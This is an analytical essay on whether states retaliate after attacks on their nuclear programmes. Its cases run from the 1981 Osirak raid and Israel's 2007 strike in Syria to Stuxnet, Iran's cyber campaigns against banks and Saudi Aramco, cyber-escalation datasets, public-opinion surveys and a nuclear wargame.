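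Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona during the 1991 Gulf War, ten years after the Osirak attack, and none landed near it. Revenge for Osirak may have been part of the motive, but Saddam had enough reason to target Dimona without it. American aircraft were bombing Iraq's own nuclear sites at the time, and Iraq was firing missiles at Israeli cities in the hope of drawing Israel into the war and splitting the coalition against it.

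### Did the raid on Osirak create a larger programme?

Iraq's more important response may have taken place in its own laboratories. France had supplied Osirak for peaceful purposes, and the reactor was under IAEA inspection. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, an International Security policy brief by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, argues that Iraq wanted the reactor for the know-how, in case it later acquired an uninspected reactor better suited to making plutonium, and did not intend to make plutonium for weapons at Osirak itself. The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021) reports that American documents released that year also suggest the reactor's European builders had already contained the danger.

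In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) concludes from new Iraqi sources that the raid on Osirak triggered a secret nuclear weapons programme that had not existed before. Her evidence includes interviews with several of the scientists. An article from the University of Southern California's Dornsife College quotes her describing Iraq's earlier effort as "both directionless and disorganized".

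After the raid on Osirak, Saddam committed to ten times as many scientists and ten times as much money at Tuwaitha, the nuclear centre where the reactor had stood, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*. Iraq had begun work on the weapon itself by 1987. Braut-Hegghammer judges that Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb when the Gulf War interrupted the programme in 1991.

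Supporters of the raid disagree. Amos Yadlin, a former head of Israeli military intelligence who flew in the attack, wrote that the Iraqi and Syrian programmes "were never fully resumed" after Israel bombed them. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during the Gulf War, thanked the Osirak pilots for making the job easier in 1991. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, an opinion piece, calls Yadlin's claim misleading at best because it omits what Iraq did after 1981.

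The critics are right to dispute the claim that Iraq's programme never fully resumed, because it expanded tenfold. The better argument for the raid is that it took away Iraq's easiest route to a bomb. France said in August 1981 that it was willing to rebuild the reactor, but a later agreement with Iraq did not provide for it. Braut-Hegghammer herself finds that the raid forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical path, and that the secret programme was grossly inefficient. She concludes that the attack had mixed effects.

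The two camps disagree partly because they are measuring different things. The raid reduced Iraq's ability to build a bomb but, according to the Iraqi sources, strengthened its determination to do so. Whether the raid brought a bomb closer depends on what Iraq would have done with an intact reactor, which cannot be established from archives. Saddam might have ordered a weapons programme anyway, since the war with Iran gave him a separate reason to want one. His scientists may also have preferred to remember their early research as harmless.

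Even so, given the timing and the testimony, the raid probably had some influence on his decision. Iraq did not retaliate militarily in 1981, but this was a poor measure of Israel's success, because Iraq spent the following decade on a secret programme that inspectors did not find and foreign governments underestimated. Scholars also ask what influenced Iran's enrichment decisions.

Iraq again responded partly with secrecy in the 1990s. In January 1993 the United States fired cruise missiles at the Zaafaraniyah uranium enrichment plant to punish Iraq for defying inspectors. Operation Desert Fox followed in December 1998, but only one of its targets, a plant with machine tools that could help make centrifuges, seems to have mattered to the nuclear programme. Iraq could do little against American ships and aircraft, but it then kept UN inspectors out for almost four years.

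### Syria: an attack that neither side described

In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help at al-Kibar, in the east of the country. The reactor had not yet started up. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert had first asked President George W. Bush to destroy it, but Bush declined. According to his memoir, as quoted by Fuhrmann, Bush feared "severe blowback" from bombing a sovereign country without warning or an announced justification.

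This time Israel did not announce the raid. Its military censor stopped Israeli newspapers from confirming it, and the government formally acknowledged it only in 2018. According to Bush's memoir, Olmert wanted to avoid forcing Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, to retaliate. Syria complained that Israeli aircraft had entered its airspace, and Assad told the BBC that they had hit an unused military building. He could then present the raid as a minor border violation. If Israel had announced that it had destroyed a secret reactor, Assad would have had to explain to Syrians both the loss and his failure to respond.

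Assad had his own reasons to keep up the pretence. *Seeking the Bomb*, a book on how states pursue nuclear weapons, points out that Syria was a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in otherwise good standing while it secretly worked on the bomb. Protesting the loss of a reactor would have meant admitting that Syria had broken the treaty. Syria bulldozed the remains, apparently to stop the IAEA from learning what had stood there. Few foreign leaders condemned Israel. Israel's silence spared Assad from having to choose between admitting the violation and looking weak.

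The secret lasted about seven months, until American officials released intelligence in April 2008 about the reactor and North Korea's part in it. Syria denied the account and still did not attack Israel. This is only weak evidence against Carson's theory, because Israel itself was still silent, any anger had had months to fade, and Assad's control of the Syrian press limited how far the story could embarrass him at home.

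Syria is not known to have rebuilt the reactor either, which sets it apart from Iraq. The International Security brief plausibly suggests that a state at an early stage may find the cost of starting again unacceptable and struggle to find another supplier, while one with more advanced technology has more to rebuild with and more officials who want to continue. Iraq was somewhere in between because it had lost its main reactor but still had scientists who could try another method.

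### How far do these cases generalise?

| Case | Did the attacker admit it? | Violent reply | Other reply | Likely reason for the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, 1942–44 | Hardly mattered in an open war | Execution of captured commandos | Repair, then an attempt to move the heavy water | Germany was already fighting the attackers |
| Egypt, 1962–63 | No, but arrests exposed Israel | None known | Tighter security; work continued | War in Yemen; many victims were foreigners in Europe |
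| Iraq, sabotage and killings before 1981 | No | None known | Work on the reactor continued | Possible doubt about the culprit |
| Iraq, Israeli raid of 1981 | Yes, within days | None at the time; Scuds at Dimona in 1991 had other motives | Complaint to the UN; a larger secret programme | War with Iran |
| Iran, raids on Bushehr from 1984 | Hardly mattered in an open war | Hard to separate from the rest of the war | Appeal to the IAEA | Iran was already fighting Iraq |
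| Iraq, Desert Fox, 1998 | Yes | No major attack | Exclusion of UN inspectors | The United States was far stronger |
| Syria, 2007 | Not until 2018 | None known | Denial; demolition of the site | Secret treaty violation; Israeli silence; military weakness |

Egypt, Iraq in 1981 and Syria are the clearest tests of peacetime retaliation, because none was in active combat with Israel at the time. None is known to have used force against Israel in the year after the attack. Three cases are too few to show that victims do not retaliate. If half of all victims retaliated, there would still be a one in eight chance that none of three did. By the usual statistical standard, which rejects any rate that would produce this result less than one time in twenty, these three cases rule out only true retaliation rates above about 63%.

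Even this calculation gives the three cases too much weight, because it treats them as independent draws from the same population. Israel was the attacker each time, and its commanders could choose to attack when they expected no reply. Later victims could also learn from earlier ones. Assad could look back at Iraq in 1981, and at several Arab defeats, when he considered what a war with Israel would bring.

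A longer list of cases does not necessarily help. Many of the 16 attacks in the companion study took place during wars, when a reprisal is hard to identify. Horschig's 70 operations include Russian hackers' targeting of American nuclear laboratories in 2022, whose purpose is unknown and may have been espionage. Braut-Hegghammer suggests that there have arguably been only three attacks aimed specifically at nuclear infrastructure, as opposed to bombing within a wider war: Norway, Osirak and Syria. Any retaliation rate for "attacks on nuclear programmes" therefore depends on the list used, and that choice may change the rate more than any new case would.

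These cases are more useful for disproving simple rules than for establishing them. Iraq did not strike back in 1981, even though it knew Israel had attacked it and had heard Israel boast about the raid, so certainty and humiliation together are not enough to produce a military response. Israel concealed its raid on Syria, but since neither country retaliated, the comparison is weak evidence that secrecy prevents retaliation. Israel's silence probably made Assad's decision easier, but he might have held back anyway.

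Egypt and Iraq were busy with other wars when they held back, but Syria was not, and it had missiles that could reach Israeli cities. Syria's weakness and its wish to hide the reactor are more convincing reasons for its restraint. Neither would apply to a state that had openly declared its enrichment plants, could rebuild them itself and had armed allies near the attacker's borders, but no state attacked before 2010 was in that position.

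## Did Iran retaliate in cyberspace for Stuxnet?

When Stuxnet reached Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, Iran had declared the plant to international inspectors, could build its own replacement centrifuges, and was arming Hezbollah on Israel's northern border. Hackers working for Iran began attacking American banks in late 2011, and in August 2012 Iran destroyed data at Saudi Arabia's national oil company. American intelligence linked the bank attacks to Western action against the nuclear programme. By then, however, Iran had more recent grievances than Stuxnet, including new sanctions and a cyber attack on its oil industry.

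### What Stuxnet did, and when Iran knew

Stuxnet was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. At Natanz it briefly made centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, spin too fast or too slowly while the operators' screens showed normal operation. Its designers wanted it to stay hidden and wear the machines out over time, as Kamiński (2020) explains in *Operation “Olympic Games”*.

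In late 2009 or early 2010 Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz, roughly a tenth of the total. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, thought Stuxnet might be the cause, because so many breakages were unusual even for a model that often failed. A common estimate is that Stuxnet delayed Iran's programme by about a year. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, considers the evidence of any impact circumstantial and suggests the worm may even have helped Iran. The Cato Institute notes that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. On any of these accounts, Iran had lost machines it could replace, so its leaders had less reason to risk a war by retaliating.

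A Belarusian security company identified Stuxnet in June 2010. That November, Iran's nuclear chief, Ali Akbar Salehi, said in an interview that "Westerners" had sent a virus to the country's nuclear sites, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Stuxnet may have destroyed 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz*. The government also admitted problems with a limited number of centrifuges, which was unusual for a state so secretive about its programme, according to *A Fierce Domain*, a history of cyber conflict.

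On 1 June 2012 the journalist David Sanger reported in the New York Times that the United States and Israel had built Stuxnet together. He wrote that the operation, called Olympic Games, began under President George W. Bush and that President Barack Obama intensified it. Neither government has officially admitted its role. Broad, Markoff and Sanger had already described Stuxnet as an American and Israeli project, in less detail, in *Israeli Test on Worm Called Crucial in Iran Nuclear Delay*, which the same newspaper published in January 2011, two months after Salehi's statement.

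### From the oil ministry to a Las Vegas casino

Iran had suffered another attack by the time Sanger's article appeared. In April 2012, malware that researchers called Wiper overwrote hard drives at the Ministry of Petroleum and the National Iranian Oil Company. The ministry's website was down for several days, but oil production and exports apparently continued. Researchers also found the spying program Flame on the ministry's computers. *Iran's Cyber Threat* (Anderson and Sadjadpour, 2018), a Carnegie Endowment study, cites reports that Israel carried out the oil attack alone.

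On 15 August 2012, a wiper called Shamoon struck Saudi Aramco, the world's largest oil company. According to *Iran Crisis Moves Into Cyberspace* (Loudermilk, 2019), it destroyed more than 30,000 computers and crippled business operations. However, oil and gas kept flowing. The attackers overwrote the drives with a picture of a burning American flag, and an unknown group called the Cutting Sword of Justice claimed responsibility. Damage estimates range from tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, and Aramco has given no official figure. Two weeks later, the malware reached RasGas, a Qatari gas company, possibly by accident.

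The clearest official attribution of the Aramco attack is in a leaked April 2013 briefing, titled *Iran*, for the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's signals intelligence service. The Intercept published the briefing in 2015. The NSA blamed Iran and called the attack the first destructive one it had seen from that country.

The campaign against American banks, which the hackers called Operation Ababil, did less lasting harm. They used thousands of hijacked computers to flood bank websites with traffic. In March 2016 American prosecutors announced charges against seven Iranians at two companies that worked for the Iranian government, including its Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. One defendant allegedly earned credit towards his military service for his part in the attacks. The Department of Justice's *Seven Iranians Working for Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps-Affiliated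 Entities Charged* (2016) lists 46 victims, mostly financial firms, and more than 176 days of attacks between late 2011 and mid-2013. Hundreds of thousands of customers lost online access to their accounts, and the banks spent tens of millions of dollars keeping their systems running, but the hackers stole no customer data.

Prosecutors also accused one of the seven, Hamid Firoozi, of repeatedly entering the control system of the Bowman Dam in Rye, New York, in August and September 2013. The access let him read the water level and the status of the sluice gate. It would normally have let him move the gate too, but staff had disconnected it for maintenance. The intrusion caused no physical damage.

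In February 2014 hackers attacked the Las Vegas Sands casino company. Its owner, Sheldon Adelson, had called the previous October for a nuclear strike on Iran if it kept its nuclear programme. The hackers stole a large amount of sensitive data and wiped computers, and Bloomberg reported that recovery could cost $40 million or more. James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, publicly blamed Iran a year later.

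### Revenge, sanctions or growing ability?

The best evidence that Iran retaliated is a single sentence in the 2013 briefing. The NSA wrote that intercepted communications indicated the bank attacks were "in retaliation to Western activities against Iran's nuclear sector", and that senior Iranian officials knew about them. The agency had little reason to exaggerate in a top-secret document for its own director. But the intercepts remain secret, and "Western activities" could mean Stuxnet, other sabotage, or the sanctions intended to stop enrichment. The agency gave no motive for the Aramco attack, noting only that Iran had suffered a similar attack on its own oil industry and had learned from it.

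Public statements are less informative. American prosecutors said the bank attacks were meant to harm America but did not connect them to Stuxnet, which would have been hard to do without drawing attention to the American role in it. Iran's foreign ministry replied to the 2016 charges that a government that had launched cyber attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities was in no position to accuse others. This shows that Iran still resented Stuxnet six years after its discovery, but it is far from an admission of retaliation.

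Timing is another way to test whether an attack was retaliation. *Iran's Lengthening Cyber Shadow* (Eisenstadt, 2016) finds that Iranian reprisals typically come one to six months after a provocation, most often four to six, and that cyber attacks follow a similar timetable.

| Iranian attack | Time since Stuxnet's discovery | More recent provocation | Time since that provocation |
|---|---|---|---|
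| Bank attacks begin, about December 2011 | 18 months | Discovery of Duqu, spyware related to Stuxnet, in September 2011 | 3 months |
| Saudi Aramco, August 2012 | 26 months | Malware in the oil ministry, April 2012 | 4 months |
| Bank attacks become almost weekly, September 2012 | 27 months | Sanger's article, June 2012 | 3 months |
| New York dam, August 2013 | 38 months | None obvious | – |
| Las Vegas Sands, February 2014 | 44 months | Adelson's remarks, October 2013 | 4 months |

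None of the attacks came within six months of Stuxnet's discovery, and most came within six months of another possible provocation. This counts against simple revenge for Stuxnet but only weakly supports any particular alternative. Between September 2011 and June 2012, Iran discovered Duqu, lost a nuclear scientist to a bombing, faced new sanctions on its oil and banks, suffered the attack on its oil ministry and found Flame, and Sanger published his account of Olympic Games. An attack on almost any date in 2012 would have followed at least one of these events within six months. Eisenstadt also bases his pattern on only a few cases and calls his conclusions tentative.

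The targets are more revealing. After computers in Iran's oil industry were wiped, Iran responded by wiping computers at Saudi Aramco, and the hackers put the word "Wiper" in Shamoon's code. The attacks on banks came while Washington was tightening sanctions on Iran's central bank. Eisenstadt adds that Iran claimed Stuxnet had infected 30,000 of its computers, the same number that Shamoon destroyed. The matching numbers are less convincing, because hackers who wipe every machine they can reach do not choose the total.

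No known Iranian attack resembles the sabotage at Natanz. Eisenstadt writes that Iran "has not responded in-kind to the Stuxnet attack", and cites this as an example of Iran avoiding a reprisal that was too risky. The Bowman Dam intrusion is the nearest parallel because it also involved industrial controls, but the intruder is accused only of looking at the system. Eisenstadt thinks Iran probably probed foreign infrastructure as a deterrent, to hint at what it could attack later. Iranian hackers also reportedly tried to attack the Israeli and Saudi power grids, but the networks they entered were decoys run by a security company.

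If the bank attacks began in December 2011, as prosecutors say, the oil malware of April 2012 cannot have started them, though it may help explain why they became almost weekly that September. The December date also discredits the explanation given by the hackers, who called themselves the Cyber Fighters of Izz al-Din al-Qassam. They demanded the removal of *Innocence of Muslims*, an anti-Islamic film that appeared online in September 2012, nine months after the first attacks. The new financial sanctions, which began in 2011, fit the start of the campaign better.

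Iran was also building up its hacking forces before it knew about Stuxnet. Anderson and Sadjadpour find little sign of hacking for the Iranian state before 2007, but such hacking grew quickly after the mass protests over the 2009 presidential election. Hackers loyal to the government spied on the opposition and attacked its websites, and in December 2009 a group called the Iranian Cyber Army took Twitter offline for several hours. In 2011 an Iranian hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch internet security company, which let the authorities spy on Gmail users in Iran. Iran would therefore probably have had hackers capable of attacking Aramco and the banks by 2012 even without Stuxnet, though this doesn't explain why it chose those targets.

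Sanctions and the malware used against Iran's oil industry best explain Iran's choice of targets. Stuxnet probably contributed as one of several grievances over the nuclear programme, which is also the most natural way to read the NSA's plural "activities". Iran might well have attacked the same companies even without Stuxnet.

### Why did Iran wait?

No known Iranian attack on the United States in the 18 months after Stuxnet's discovery came close to the scale of the later bank campaign. But in February 2011 the Iranian Cyber Army defaced the websites of Voice of America, a US government broadcaster, which Anderson and Sadjadpour count among Iran's first disruptive attacks on the United States. Uncertainty about the culprit, the main cause of restraint in the model by Baliga and colleagues, may explain part of the delay. Salehi blamed "Westerners" in 2010 but did not identify a government,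 and a reprisal needs a more specific target. This explanation is weaker for the months after January 2011, when the New York Times linked Stuxnet to the United States and Israel.

Lack of skill is a weaker explanation. Iran could not have built its own Stuxnet, but the bank attacks needed only a few young computer experts, and its hackers had already disrupted Twitter. Iran may have wanted to play down the damage. It had admitted to problems with only a few centrifuges, and a large public reprisal would have undermined that claim. Iran may also have retaliated in ways that outsiders did not see or recognise as retaliation. In 2011, for instance, the International Atomic Energy Agency alleged that Iran had tampered with the electronic devices of visiting nuclear inspectors.

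Under Carson's theory of secrecy, both newspaper reports should have increased the pressure on Iran to retaliate. No Iranian attack of Shamoon's size is known to have followed the first report in 2011, which counts against the theory. Shamoon struck Aramco within eleven weeks of Sanger's fuller article of June 2012, and the bank attacks intensified the next month. This fits the theory better, but the oil malware and the new sanctions came in the same months, so the article's effect is impossible to isolate.

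The most destructive attack hit a Saudi company, Aramco, which is also odd if public anger at Washington drove the response. Anderson and Sadjadpour argue that Saudi networks had poor defences and that Iran could hurt an American ally more easily than America itself. Loudermilk suggests that an insider at Aramco may have helped the attackers. He also thinks Iran may have deliberately limited itself to temporary disruption in the United States because heavier damage could have provoked a serious response. If so, Iran attacked a Saudi company partly because it feared American retaliation.

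### The lull that came with diplomacy

In November 2013 Iran and six powers announced an interim nuclear agreement, and Iranian cyber attacks on the United States declined as the talks progressed. The attack on Sands was the main exception. Anderson and Sadjadpour report that disruptive attacks fell further after the full nuclear deal of July 2015.

The lull in cyber attacks suggests that Iran had used them to apply pressure in an ongoing dispute. If the main motive had been revenge for Stuxnet, an agreement on enrichment and sanctions should have made little difference, since nobody had apologised for the sabotage or compensated Iran for its centrifuges. The lull also suggests central control, because freelance hackers would have had no reason to stop because of diplomacy.

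The lull has other possible explanations. Reports of cyber attacks on Iran also became rarer, so Iran may have been responding to fewer provocations. The banks had also improved their defences, and an attempted attack in July 2013, four months before the interim agreement, had little visible effect. Iran might have abandoned the campaign even without the agreement because it no longer worked.

The July 2015 nuclear deal reduced only some of Iran's hacking. Eisenstadt reports that spying on American officials, journalists and academics increased afterwards. An updated version of Shamoon destroyed data at Saudi government bodies and companies between November 2016 and January 2017. It contained references to Yemen, where Iran and Saudi Arabia backed opposing sides, and it overwrote drives with a photograph of Alan Kurdi, a Syrian refugee child who had drowned. The United States left the nuclear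 deal in 2018. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, the United States attacked the computers of Iranian weapons systems.

### What a victim learns from the weapon

Unlike a bomb, malware can leave the victim with a copy of the weapon. Security companies such as Symantec and Kaspersky also analysed Stuxnet and published their findings, which Eisenstadt believes gave Iran invaluable insight. Reading about an attack also helps the victim repair its defences. According to Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013), Barzashka argues that Stuxnet exposed weaknesses at Natanz that would otherwise have stayed hidden. In March 2012 Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, created a Supreme Council of Cyberspace to centralise decisions about cyber policy in a single body that answered to him.

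Iran could not reuse Stuxnet against its attackers. The worm depended on details of the equipment at Natanz, tests on similar centrifuges from Libya, and people who could carry it into the plant. The code alone would not give Iran any of these for a different target. Publishing an analysis of malware also makes it less useful to attackers, because antivirus companies and network administrators can use the findings to block it.

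Wiper was much easier to imitate than Stuxnet, because destroying files on office computers does not require knowledge of centrifuges. Early analysts of Shamoon concluded that Wiper had probably inspired it. That does not mean Iran reused the code, and Anderson and Sadjadpour find no Iranian attack that needed tools beyond Iran's own abilities. Iran seems to have learned from Wiper that a fairly crude program could do great financial damage to an oil company. This kind of learning can harm third parties. Whoever attacked Iran's oil ministry showed Iran a method that it then used against Saudi Arabia.

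### Israel and Iran, 2020 to 2024

In late April 2020 hackers attacked the control systems of water and sewage facilities in Israel. They did little damage, but the head of Israel's National Cyber Directorate, Yigal Unna, said they could have caused water shortages or added the wrong amount of chlorine. Officials told reporters that Iran was responsible, which Iran denied. On 9 May computers failed at the Shahid Rajaee port in Bandar Abbas, and trucks and ships queued for days. The Washington Post reported, citing officials, that Israel appeared to be behind the attack, probably in retaliation for the one on its water system.

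The two attacks were about two weeks apart, far less than the four to six months that Eisenstadt considers typical of Iran. Israel may have replied so quickly because it already had access to the port's computers and was waiting for a reason to use it. The reply was also roughly proportionate, since both attacks hit civilian infrastructure and neither is known to have killed anyone.

A group calling itself Predatory Sparrow claimed a series of attacks inside Iran. In July 2021 hackers disrupted the railways and posted messages on station boards telling passengers to call the supreme leader's office. That October an attack on the payment system for subsidised fuel affected petrol stations across the country. In June 2022 the group claimed attacks on three steel companies and released a video that appeared to show molten steel spilling and starting a fire. One of the companies denied that its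 plant was damaged. If the video is genuine, the steel plant attack is one of the few known cases since Stuxnet in which hackers broke industrial machinery.

In December 2023, during the war in Gaza, Predatory Sparrow attacked Iran's fuel system again. Iran's oil minister said about 70% of petrol stations were out of service. The group described the attack as a response to aggression by Iran and its proxies. Iran accuses Israel of being behind the group, and many outside experts suspect the same, but Israel has never admitted a connection.

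Iran's known replies were mostly less ambitious. After the 2021 fuel attack, hackers published personal data from an Israeli gay dating site, and American and Israeli officials linked such leaks to Iran. In November 2023, hackers broke into Israeli-made controllers at several American water utilities and left anti-Israel messages on the screens. In February 2024, the US Treasury sanctioned six officials of the Revolutionary Guards' cyber command over this campaign.

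Neither state is known to have answered any of these attacks with an open military strike. Iran first fired missiles and drones directly at Israel in April 2024, in response to an air strike that had killed Iranian generals at its consulate compound in Damascus.

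## Do cyber attacks generally lead to escalation?

Like Iran and Israel, most other pairs of rivals have not answered hacking with open military strikes. Between 2000 and 2016, states answered about a third of the known cyber operations against them with operations of their own, which were rarely more severe. Some researchers think this is because cyber weapons are too weak to start wars, which would make sabotage by malware fairly safe for the attacker. Others think states have avoided the attacks that would provoke a war, in which case their past restraint is a poor guide to what would follow an attack that wrecked a nuclear programme.

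### Counting attacks and replies

The political scientists Brandon Valeriano, Ryan Maness and Benjamin Jensen maintain the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset (DCID) with several colleagues. It covers only pairs of states, or dyads, that are already rivals. Each entry is a whole operation, which may include thousands of separate intrusions. According to the Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*, the team collects incidents from public sources, attaches a news article and a technical report to each, and leaves out crime and attacks by non-state groups.

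The coders sort operations into espionage, disruption and degradation. Disruption is low-effort harassment, such as flooding a website with traffic, and degradation is damage to the target's networks or to anything those networks control. They also score each operation's severity from 1, for probing a network, to 10, for mass deaths. No incident up to 2020 scored above 6.

In a paper for the Cato Institute, Valeriano and Jensen analysed 272 cyber operations from 2000 to 2016. In 89 cases (33%), the target replied with a cyber operation within a year. These replies usually matched the severity of the original attack or fell below it. Fifty-four were minor, such as defaced websites, and 25 of the other 35 were American operations against repeated Russian and Chinese hacking.

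Counting any attack within one year as retaliation may make retaliation look more common than it was. A state that hacked its rival at random times, about once every two and a half years, would by chance do so within a year after 33% of the rival's attacks.

Most of the operations are also unlike sabotage. A later version of the dataset has 433 incidents from 2000 to 2020, of which 61% are espionage and only 10.7%, or about 46, are degradation. Those 46 are the closest comparison for a malware attack on a rival's centrifuges. Even if none of them led to a military strike, the true risk could still be as high as 6% per attack, at 95% confidence. According to Valeriano and Jensen, the American effort to disrupt North Korean missile tests by cyber means avoided escalation but failed to stop the missile programme.

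EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents*, from a European research group, lists 3,416 incidents between 2000 and 2024, almost eight times as many as the DCID. It covers four more years and has broader inclusion criteria, which admit attacks by politically motivated hackers and, since February 2023, any attack on critical infrastructure, whoever was responsible. A retaliation rate calculated from this dataset could be very different from one based on the DCID, even if no government had behaved differently.

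### Why harsh replies are rare

In *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019), Erica Borghard (now Lonergan) and Shawn Lonergan argue that cyber weapons are poor tools for escalation. They returned to the subject in their book *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023).

They argue first that cyber attacks need preparation for each target. A bomb that can destroy an aircraft hangar can also destroy a factory, but a cyber weapon needs a way into a particular network and may work on only one version of its software. The most valuable targets often run customised systems with no internet connection, so a government that wants to retaliate within a week may not have access to anything important. Attackers also lose access when the defender updates its software. General Paul Nakasone, then head of US Cyber Command, said in 2019 that its tools rarely lasted six months, whereas a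 guided bomb might remain useful for 5 to 15 years.

The damage from cyber attacks is also uncertain and usually temporary. In 2015, an attack on Ukrainian power companies, attributed to Russia, cut off 225,000 customers for several hours and caused no reported casualties. The Lonergans use Hurricane Sandy as a guide to what a much worse attack could do. The hurricane left more than 8.5 million Americans without power in 2012, some for weeks. The power cuts killed about 50 people, fewer than a modest bombing campaign could kill. NotPetya, malware that spread through multinational companies in 2017, cost an estimated $10 billion, but no victim treated it as an act of war.

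Using a cyber weapon reveals the attacker's access, which the victim can close off, so a government may prefer to save that access for spying or a more serious crisis. Hacking back also rarely achieves much. In Valeriano and Jensen's data, only 11 of 272 cyber operations produced even a temporary concession, and all 11 were combined with other pressure, such as sanctions or military threats.

Finally, the Lonergans think states will seldom respond to hacking with military force, because hacking has not caused the kind of deaths that make the public demand a military response. They found two exceptions up to 2019: an American drone campaign against Islamic State hackers in 2015 and an Israeli air strike on Hamas hackers in 2019. Both targeted non-state groups, and neither widened the conflict.

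South Korea's behaviour fits this account. *The Cyber Escalation Fallacy* describes at least four major North Korean cyber attacks on the South, including one in 2013 that disrupted banks and broadcasters. The South Korean government did little more than blame the North, directly or by implication. But it had other reasons for caution, since Seoul is within range of North Korean artillery.

The slow preparation and fragile access that the Lonergans describe make it harder for a victim of sabotage to retaliate by hacking, but they don't prevent a missile strike. Of the Lonergans' points, only the limited damage from cyber attacks makes a strike less likely. The Lonergans accept that a state with a lot at stake and no adequate cyber option might turn to conventional force, but they expect this to be rare because a single cyber incident is unlikely to be harmful enough. This reasoning is less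 convincing if the incident destroys equipment that a government considers essential to its survival.

States can also gain access to an adversary's systems before a crisis. In 2018, for example, there were reports of Russian malware inside American critical infrastructure. The Lonergans reply that defenders may discover such access before a crisis, and that after an exchange of attacks both sides need time to find new ways in. That delay gives leaders a chance to calm down. This part of their argument would be weaker if attackers could find and exploit new vulnerabilities much faster.

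*What do we know about cyber escalation?* (Jensen and Valeriano, 2019) goes further and argues that cyber operations can give leaders a way out of a crisis. After Turkey shot down a Russian warplane in 2015, hackers attacked Turkish banks and government websites. In June 2019, after Iran shot down a US drone, the United States responded with a cyber attack. In both cases the hacking may have taken the place of a military strike. But both crises began with a physical attack, so these examples don't show how a state would respond to cyber sabotage, such as malware that damages a laboratory.

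### Do people treat hacking like bombing?

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans about cyber, air and nuclear attacks that caused the same casualties or financial losses. According to an article in Good Authority, respondents were less willing to retaliate for the cyber attacks than for the others, and were reluctant to use force even if a cyber attack had killed thousands.

It isn't clear why many people are reluctant to support retaliation for cyber attacks. *Responding to Uncertainty*, a study of how secrecy affects support for retaliation, notes that people have similar psychological reactions to cyber and conventional terrorism. Part of the reason may be that people fear losing a cyber war. The Washington Post described a survey of about 1,000 people, many of whom would not support even a digital response to a cyber attack as damaging as an air strike. The researchers thought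 that people often feared the United States would suffer more in a long exchange because it depends heavily on the internet.

*Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace* (Leal and Musgrave, 2023) describes a conjoint experiment in which Americans judged invented attacks whose features varied at random, allowing researchers to separate the effect of each feature. Respondents supported answering a cyber attack with another cyber attack. The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022) reports that they chose harsher responses as the harm increased, though not in proportion, and treated billions of dollars of damage much like several deaths. Whether the target was a business, a hospital or the military mattered less.

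This is compatible with Kreps and Schneider's result. People may want a harsher response as the damage grows, but still a milder one than they would want after a bombing that did the same damage. If the kind of target matters little, the public may also not demand extra retaliation for an attack on a strategic laboratory. That is a guess, because a national nuclear programme can have a prestige that an ordinary military target lacks.

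In *Warring from the virtual to the real*, Kreps and Das find that public attitudes also depend partly on whether both American parties agree about who carried out the attack. *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack*, in The National Interest, reports a poll about a large Russian spying operation discovered in 2020. Among women, half supported sanctions, 27% a cyber attack and 13% a physical response. Only 48% of Americans had seen "some" or "a lot" of news about the hack, which may help explain the low support for retaliation. Because the hack was espionage, the poll is weak evidence of how people would react to a destructive attack.

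Not every survey found such strong restraint. *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (The Monkey Cage, 2018) describes an online experiment with 800 people, in which respondents chose to limit escalation about 43% of the time. The results seemed to depend on the type of government involved.

Most of these respondents were Americans imagining an attack, and none was responsible for the consequences. The surveys are useful for estimating public pressure on an elected government, but much less useful for predicting what Iran's or North Korea's leaders would do.

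### A wargame about nuclear command

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) studied group decision-making through a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams, run at universities, military colleges and other institutions in several countries. About 71% of the players were American, and most had at least 15 years of professional experience. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the milder of two crises, the neighbour stirred up an uprising and took over a border region. In the severe one, it invaded and prepared its nuclear forces.

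Some teams, chosen at random, received a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear weapons. Others were told that the neighbour had a similar weapon against them, and the rest faced both conditions or neither.

| What the team had | Nuclear alert in the mild crisis | Used the cyber weapon in the mild crisis | Used it in the severe crisis | Used nuclear weapons in the severe crisis |
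|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapon only | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Cyber weapon and own weakness | 38% | Roughly 22% | 92% | 11% |
| Own weakness only | 28% | Not supplied | Not supplied | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Not supplied | Not supplied | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the mild crisis. In the severe crisis, only about nine teams (9%) did, and all of them had the cyber weapon. If the weapon made no difference, the chance that all nine would come from the half of the teams that had it would be about one in 500. The difference between 21% and 11% is much less reliable because it depends on a handful of teams.

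Wargame teams that had only a cyber vulnerability did not launch their nuclear weapons early, as many people fear a state would if it thought hackers were about to disable them. Many of these teams' players said the vulnerability made them more cautious, partly because they doubted their own weapons would work. But some teams gave junior commanders the authority to launch, or planned to automate the decision, which would increase the danger of an accidental nuclear war.

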